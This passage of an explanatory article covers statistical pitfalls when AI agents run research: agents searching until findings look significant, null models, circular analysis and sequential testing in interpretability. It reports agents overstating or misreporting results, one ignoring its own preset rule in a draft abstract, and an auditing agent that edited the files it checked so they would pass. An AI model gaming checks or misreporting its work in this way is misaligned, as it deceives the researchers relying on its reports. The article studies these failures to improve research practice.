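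Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to plans that lacked a decision rule, such as "support the hypothesis if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant". Under the third prompt, 12 of Claude Code's 20 plans had no such rule, and at least 10 of those runs supported the hypothesis. But having a rule evidently didn't prevent the change. Since 18 of the 20 runs supported the hypothesis, at least 6 of the 8 with a rule must have done so, compared with none of the 11 with a rule under the neutral prompt. Strict rules became rarer, and only 2 conclusions quoted the rule from the plan, down from 10. A rule is more likely to help if someone other than the agent sets it and checks that the agent applied it.

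The results of the two studies differ on whether a stated belief shifts estimates, which may be due to their designs. Miao and colleagues compared opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. The agents in the first study had to revise their models through ten rounds, whereas those in the second wrote a plan before starting. Nobody seems to have tested which of these design differences matters.

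### Correcting for an agent's search

AI agents can produce false positives even without a belief about what the result should be. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Some corrected their p-values for multiple comparisons, but this didn't fix the problem because they had chosen which comparisons to count after seeing the data.

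The proposed correction makes use of the fact that agents can start again. The analyst draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's chosen analysis on each. Some subsamples give a p-value at least as low as the reported one, u, and others don't. The analyst then restarts the agent on subsamples of both kinds and records how often it chooses the same analysis. If a₁ is that share for the favourable subsamples and a₀ the share for the rest, the corrected p-value is

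u a₁ / (u a₁ + (1 − u) a₀)

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.02 and chooses the same analysis on 60% of favourable subsamples but only 20% of the others. The corrected value is (0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.2), or about 0.058. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, the two rates are equal and the p-value stays at 0.02. In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%.

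The method assumes that the data contain many independent units and that the researcher wrote the prompt before seeing any results. It could suit a claim about how a model responds to thousands of separate prompts. It can't help with a claim about the twelve months, because analyzing only six of them would address a different question.

Fixing each analysis before its data arrive also reduces false positives. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models each spent ten rounds searching for the best way to adjust an estimate, again with no true effect. When they could see all the data, the false positive rate rose from the expected 5% to between 9.6% and 12.5%. When they had to fix each round's analysis before seeing that round's data, the rate was between 5.4% and 7.9%. These rates are far below those that Gunsilius and colleagues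 reported, probably because these models could change only the adjustment, not the question.

### Agents that study neural networks

Interpretability agents also give different answers from one run to the next. *How to train your model organism* (2026) ran one agent five times on the same network, and its descriptions of the network's decision rule varied in content and accuracy. The researchers dropped the best and worst runs and averaged the other three.

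Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, show how much it matters which run a reader sees. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, experimented on each component of a known circuit and described what that component did. Another step then grouped components with similar descriptions. To score a grouping of attention heads without experts, the researchers swapped the weights of pairs of heads and measured how much the model's output changed. A high score means heads in the same group are more interchangeable than heads in different groups.

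| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent beat the experts on three of the five tasks when scored by its best grouping, but on none when scored by its average. The acronym scores had a standard deviation of 0.17 over 15 groupings, so even if they varied only by chance around their average, the best would be expected to be about 0.27. The actual best of 0.30 is therefore hardly evidence of an unusually good run.

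Agreement with published work is also weak evidence that an agent has discovered something. Claude could list the heads in the indirect object circuit and their functions before running any experiments. To test whether Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Claude's accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the results were scrambled, so memory alone doesn't explain its answers.

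Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small transformers built from known programs, so the agents' answers could be checked. The best agent assigned 79% of components to the right one of five roles, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common role. The agent proposes a hypothesis, tests it, and tries another if the test refutes it. Researchers need to count these attempts, because if five wrong hypotheses each have an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 41%.

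The number of candidates an agent reports testing can greatly understate how many it searched. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked ten agents to find the sparse autoencoder feature that best represented a concept, such as Portuguese text, in Google's Gemma 2 9B. According to the logs, Claude Opus 5 tested about 80 candidate features per search and Claude Sonnet 5 about 14. But the agents found these candidates with a tool that ranked all 131,072 features on texts the agents had written. Correcting for only 80 comparisons would therefore leave out more than 99.9% of the features searched.

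The researchers tested each chosen feature on new texts and checked whether adding it to the activations produced the concept in the model's output. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, while features chosen by experts scored 85.6. Some agents misread their own results. In one search, Opus 5 submitted a "Portuguese" feature that activated more strongly on an English translation (4.50) than on the Portuguese sentence (3.81). Other features that had seemed to work on an agent's own texts did not activate on ordinary Portuguese sentences but did activate on an English warranty notice.

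### Auditing agents' research

*The Story is Not the Science* introduced MechEvalAgent, an agent that audits interpretability research by reading the plan, rerunning the code and comparing the results with the report. The test set had 30 projects, 20 by agents and 10 by people. The tool found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, and 51 that they missed. When it couldn't run code, its agreement with the reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45%.

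More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed one of coherence. These rates are somewhat harsh, because a project had to pass a check in all three runs of the tool, and many of the coding errors were ones that the research agent had later fixed. The individual cases are more worrying:

- An agent studying indirect objects wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the proposed circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which means it slightly preferred the wrong name.
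- Another agent calculated its main measure on only the first 20 examples without saying so. The full set gave 0.72 instead of 0.66.
- A third claimed that a circuit was important, although removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

The auditor needs watching too. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass.

Planning an analysis in advance helps only if someone checks the report against the plan. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that planned null controls and wrote a rule that it would qualify its claim if the controls matched the real result. The controls produced changes just as large, but the agent didn't follow the rule in its draft abstract. A reviewing agent caught this, and the final version said that the effect "was not established".

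### What a log must record

Bai, first author of *The Story is Not the Science*, points out in a post about the tool that people usually publish a tidied history of their research, whereas agents naturally record their detours. That record shows a reader how many analyses were tried only if it covers the whole project. A researcher who launches 50 agents and publishes one complete log has still hidden the other 49 runs. The log has to list every run, including any that crashed or that someone stopped early, with the model version, the full prompt and any changes a person made to the prompt after seeing results.

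It must also include every measure the agent computed and discarded, and the number of items each tool ranked or filtered. Without these counts, a reader can't tell a real effect from the best of thousands of chance results, such as the correlation of 0.36 in the earlier example of a search through attention heads.

Each number in an agent's report needs a link to the run that produced it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) found that most unsupported numbers in papers by nine research agents were real values attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. Checking only that a number appears in the files would therefore miss nearly all of these errors.

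Finally, the log must state the stopping rule, because readers need it to interpret the number of attempts. When there is no effect, an agent that runs independent tests until one gives a p-value below 0.05 will eventually get one, after 20 tests on average, whereas an agent with a fixed budget of 20 tests may find none. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises its hypotheses and experiments until a verification agent judges the conclusions reliable and robust, or until the budget runs out. Checking conclusions with other methods, datasets or models makes a false success less likely, but readers still need to know how many revisions preceded the final result.

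If the prompt, tools and stopping rule are recorded, someone else can rerun the entire search on data without the claimed structure. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that a negative control must go through the whole procedure, including the rules for selecting results. For an interpretability agent, this would mean giving it the same instructions and a network with random weights, then counting how often it returns an equally impressive finding. Thomas and colleagues propose registering the plan for the next model release, which would add a check that doesn't depend on the log being complete.

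## How to choose a null model and a held-out test

Before rerunning a search on data without the claimed structure, researchers must decide what other structure to remove. Every null model removes some structure and keeps the rest, so a result that beats it rules out only explanations based entirely on the structure it keeps.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys | Explanation it can rule out |
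|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Architecture, inputs and analysis | Everything the network learned | The pattern appears without training |
| Shuffled labels | All activations, and the number of examples per label | The link between activations and labels | The analysis fits any labels this well |
| Shuffled pairings | Both sets of items and the layout of each | Which item goes with which | The two layouts are enough, whatever the pairing |
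| Random directions | The activations and the size of the change | The meaning of the direction | Any change of this size has the same effect |
| Size-matched random circuits | The number of edges | The choice of edges | Any circuit this large does as well |
| Simple word statistics | How often words occur together | Whatever a language model learns beyond those counts | Word counts alone produce the pattern |

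The choice of null model should start with the most mundane explanation a critic could offer. Suppose a probe separates true sentences from false ones, and the critic suspects that it only detects the word "not". Shuffling the labels breaks every link between sentences and labels, including the one between "not" and falsehood, so the probe would outperform one trained on shuffled labels even if the critic were right. A network with random weights is a better null because its activations still carry information about whether a sentence contains "not".

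*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* uses the term "strawman" for a null model that leaves out known facts, and estimates that the problem has affected more than 3,000 studies in the field in a decade. It recommends null data that match every known feature and are otherwise as random as possible. For the circle of months, word counts are a known feature, since Karkada and colleagues derived the circle from them. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the derivation to other symmetries, including one that produces the "circle of fifths" in vectors for musical chords. Anyone who finds a ring of chords in a model should therefore compare it with vectors computed from chord counts rather than with random points, which leave those counts out.

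### Different nulls for different measures

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) had models play a game with a hidden rule. On each turn, the model sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf", and answers left or right. A correct answer earns $25 or $5, depending on the word, and a wrong one earns nothing. From time to time, without warning, the correct answer for every word switches to the other side. A model that has worked out that there are two rules can fix all four answers after a single mistake.

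The researchers sorted activations from correct turns into eight groups, one for each combination of rule, answer and reward. They then measured how the activations represent the rule in three ways:

- **Decoding accuracy:** A linear classifier learns to tell the four groups under one rule from the four under the other, and the researchers test it on held-out turns.
- **Generalisation across groups:** The classifier learns from three groups on each side and has to classify the remaining two.
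- **Parallelism:** Four arrows connect the average positions of the groups on one side to those on the other. The score is the average cosine between the arrows, using the best of the 24 ways to pair the groups.

For decoding accuracy, the null shuffles the labels of individual turns. For the other two measures, the null keeps the labels fixed and shuffles the order of the activation's dimensions separately for each group. Each group remains a tight cluster but moves to an unrelated place.

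For the generalisation measure, a label shuffle would understate how much accuracy varies by chance. Each test covers two groups of 15 turns, and the accuracy after a label shuffle has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Moving each tight cluster as a whole to a random place usually puts all of it on one side of the classifier's boundary, so the accuracy is usually 0%, 50% or 100%, with a standard deviation of about 35 points. Averaging over the 16 ways to choose the held-out groups reduces both standard deviations, but moving whole clusters still gives a more realistic estimate of chance variation.

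This null is still fairly easy to beat. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions that all the groups share, and shuffling each group's dimensions separately spreads that variation out. The groups end up nearly at right angles to one another, which makes parallel arrows rarer than they would be among random points with the same spread as the real activations. Drawing eight random positions with that spread would be a stricter null.

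Zeng and Wang's main result is that generalisation for the rule was 0.090 higher, and parallelism 0.081 higher, in sessions where the model inferred the switch than in sessions where it didn't. They tested these differences by shuffling sessions between the two kinds 10,000 times, then corrected for all 35 ways of dividing eight groups into two halves. However, they shuffled sessions across 11 models of different sizes. Larger models inferred the switch more often and had higher decoding accuracy for the rule, so model size may explain part of the differences. Shuffling only within each model would remove this explanation.

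Their training experiment avoids the problem by comparing each model with itself. Training that only made the arrows more parallel, with no next-word prediction, raised the share of inference sessions from 16.2% to 43.2%. The gain was large when they trained the higher layers and small when they trained the lower ones, so extra training in general probably doesn't explain it. But the training used the hidden rule and the right answers to define the groups, so a control with scrambled groups would be useful.

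### Circular analysis

The most common mistake in testing a pattern is circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose a layer or feature and to test it. In a simulation by the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, the analyst selects a brain region because it responds more to condition A than to condition D, then compares A with B. The true difference between A and B is zero, but the comparison gives p < 0.01 because regions where noise raised A are more likely to be selected. The false effect disappears when the analyst selects the region with independent data.

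Suppose an analyst trains a probe for a property on each of 32 layers, and none of the layers contains that property. With 200 test sentences, each probe's accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points around 50%. If the layers were independent, the best probe would score about 57% on average, which would give a p-value of 0.02 if it were the only probe tested. Real layers resemble one another, so the best score is usually inflated by less than this.

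Circularity can also enter when researchers divide their data into groups. In an example from *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a treatment has no overall effect on a set of neurons, so the researchers split the neurons by their activity before the treatment. The quiet neurons then seem to fire more after treatment, and the active ones less. Noise alone can produce this, because a neuron with an unusually low first measurement will usually have a higher second one. The same would happen to autoencoder features grouped by their activity on one small batch of text.

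Splitting the data removes this bias only if the analyst makes every choice on the first part, including the principal components, normalisation, outlier rule and pass mark, and then runs the test once on the second part. Sentences from the same template or document should all go into the same part, since near-copies in both parts would let the choices fit the test data. If the analyst changes the layer after a disappointing test result and tests again on the same data, those data are no longer held out.

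Another remedy is to choose the plot without looking at the labels. An analyst can pick the plot in which seven unlabelled points look most like a circle, then check which point is which day. If the days' positions are unrelated to the calendar, the days are as likely to be in order in this plot as in one picked at random. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar method for brain recordings, in which the analyst chooses the time window from an average over all conditions.

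### Levels of held-out validation

The easiest level of held-out test uses new prompts, which should differ from the original ones in more than a name or a number. For example, Zeng and Wang used different made-up words for training and evaluation, and generated new sequences of turns.

Testing a description on new concepts shows whether it predicts anything beyond the items that suggested it. The helix for numbers passed this test by predicting usable activations for numbers left out of the fit. A fixed set such as the weekdays has no new members to test, but someone who claims that models put cyclic concepts on circles can test the compass points or the signs of the zodiac.

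New training seeds can rule out an accident of one training run only if there are enough of them. If a pattern appears in three out of three networks, it could still be absent from as many as 63% of networks trained the same way, at the 95% confidence level. With 20 out of 20, the limit falls to 14%.

Testing a result on new model families varies the architecture, the tokenizer and some of the training text. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) retested the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL by measuring how strongly small changes to an early activation affect a later layer. In Llama and Mistral, the effect was weakest near the seven days whichever way they pushed the activation, while in GPT-2 XL this pattern was clearest for pushes along the circle. Different families still learn from much of the same web text, so three families provide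 less evidence than three independent experiments would.

The wording of a claim determines which of these tests it needs. Testing "this head in GPT-2 small copies names" requires new prompts, while testing the broader claim that "language models copy names with such heads" requires new model families.

### Checking results as they arrive

Researchers often look at a result after a few hundred prompts and then decide whether to run more. An ordinary p-value is calculated as if they had fixed the number of prompts in advance. If there is no effect and they test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, they will get at least one significant result about 19% of the time. With 100 batches, the figure is about 37%.

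*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) deals with this by using confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every prompt, and with 95% probability all the intervals contain the true average. The researcher can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

A simple way to build one is to divide the permitted 5% error among all possible sample sizes. The interval after n prompts gets an error rate of δₙ = 6 × 0.05/(π²n²), and these rates add up to 0.05 over all n. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the interval extends √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)) on either side of the average. After 2,000 prompts, this distance is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a single planned check.

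A method based on betting gives much narrower intervals. For each candidate value m of the true average, the analyst starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and updates it after every score:

new capital = old capital × (1 + λ × (score − m))

The analyst sets the bet λ before seeing the score. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The analyst rejects m when the capital reaches 20, and the interval consists of the values of m not yet rejected.

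Asiaee applied this to circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of normal behaviour that returned when he copied the circuit's activations from a normal prompt into a run on a corrupted one. A circuit of 13 attention heads averaged 0.972. With m = 0.90, always placing the largest permitted bet of ½ would multiply the capital by about 1.036 per prompt, so the capital would pass 20 after 85 prompts. The actual run took 102 prompts, partly because the bets start at zero, while the simpler method took 1,875.

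When scanning many components, the analyst divides the permitted error rate by the number of components (a Bonferroni correction). For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the capital must then reach 2,880 instead of 20. At the same growth rate, that takes about 225 prompts instead of 85, so a large effect can still pass the stricter threshold with a modest number of prompts.

The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, if they give those results less weight in the average. But if they change the layer or the score after seeing results, they are making a new claim and need new data to test it. And a narrow interval doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. A circuit of only three heads averaged 0.964, so the larger circuit's high score is little evidence that all 13 heads matter.

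### Weekdays on a circle

These tests can be used together to check the claim that weekdays lie in order on a circle. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 6!/2 = 360 ways, if rotations and mirror images count as the same. An analyst who plots every pair of the first five principal components gets 10 plots per layer, or 960 plots across 32 layers and 3 ways of normalising the activations.

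| Items | Circular orders | Correct orders expected by chance in 960 views |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seasons | 3 | 320 |
| 7 weekdays | 360 | 2.7 |
| 8 compass points | 2,520 | 0.4 |
| 12 months | 19,958,400 | 0.00005 |

If the views were independent, the chance of finding at least one with the weekdays in order would be 93%, so one such plot picked from the whole set is almost worthless as evidence. A plot with the months in order would be convincing even after the same search.

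A Bonferroni correction would be too strict for the weekdays. It requires a p-value below 0.05/960, or 0.00005, but even a perfect circle in a single view can't give a p-value below 1/360, or 0.0028.

Relabelling the days while keeping the points fixed gives an exact test of the whole search. The p-value for finding calendar order in at least one view is the number of different orders that appear across the 960 views, divided by the 360 possible orders. If neighbouring layers are so alike that only 90 different orders appear, p is 0.25.

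Counting the views in calendar order is a more sensitive test, provided the analyst chooses it in advance. If 200 of the 960 views are in calendar order, at most three other orders can appear at least that often, so p is at most 4/360, or 0.011.

Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations for each day of the week and found the shortest closed path through the seven averages in the full activation space, so they did not have to choose a pair of components. The path visited the days in calendar order in every case they checked. For one layer fixed in advance, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 360.

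A test for whether the days form a circle needs to limit the gap between Sunday and Monday as well as check calendar order, because days along an arch have the same order. The limit could be twice the average gap between neighbouring days.

A held-out test of the order needs other networks, with the rule for choosing the layer and plane fixed beforehand. New prompts can't show whether the order is a coincidence, because if the seven average positions happen to fall in calendar order in one network, they will usually do so again on the next thousand sentences. Each new network has a 1 in 360 chance of passing by luck. The chance that two both pass by luck is 1 in 129,600 if their coincidences are independent.

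New prompts can still show whether the circle exists outside the analyst's templates. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. They used a third of them to find the plane of the circle and examined the rest. The activations for each day were widely scattered, by 0.65 times the circle's radius. The researchers then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius and left seven separate clusters, because the preceding text had mostly moved all seven days together.

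The analyst next changes the activation at the word for the starting day, as Engels and colleagues did. To test the circle itself, the analyst rotates the activation within the plane by a seventh of a turn. On a prompt such as "Two days from Monday is", the answer should move from Wednesday to Thursday, and the same rotation should move the answer by one day for the other six starting days too. Seven unrelated positions would not produce this result. As a control, the analyst makes a change of the same size in a random direction.

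An intervention can also show that a claim is too strong. Engels and colleagues reported that "very early on Monday" shifts towards Sunday, which suggests that points between the days represent times. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved the activation about as far. They then gave Llama prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, about the same as moving it in a random direction.

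They had found a direction outside the plane by comparing late times with early ones. Moving the same distance along that direction changed the prediction by one to two hours. This positive control shows that the experiment could have detected an effect. It supports their conclusion that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle, and that points between them don't represent the time of day.

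### The cost of strictness

A null model can exclude the structure a researcher wants to study. Word counts produce a circle of months, so a researcher who accepts only structure beyond word counts will reject that circle, even if a language model uses it to answer questions. This null is suitable for testing whether the language model has learned something beyond word counts. To test whether it uses the circle, a researcher should compare an intervention on the circle with an intervention in another direction.

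Fixing choices in advance can also make researchers miss a real effect. Bowman and colleagues point out that responses vary between experiments, so a fixed time window can miss them, which is partly why researchers adjust their windows after seeing the data. Fixing the choice of layer carries the same risk.

Small exploratory studies are an efficient way to find candidates for stricter tests. Suppose 10 of 100 suspected patterns are real, and a lenient test at the 5% level detects 80% of the real ones. On average, 8 real patterns and 4.5 false ones pass. Repeating the test on these patterns with fresh data leaves about 6.4 real ones and 0.2 false ones, and only about a dozen patterns need the new data. Tightening the original test to the 0.1% level would keep only about 2.7 of the real ones.

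This works only if readers can tell which stage a result has reached. Researchers should label exploratory work as such in the abstract, report how many views or features they examined, and describe a test that could prove the pattern wrong. They should not attach an uncorrected p-value to the best plot. Engels and colleagues reported the size and limits of their search, which made it easier for others to judge and retest the circles they found.
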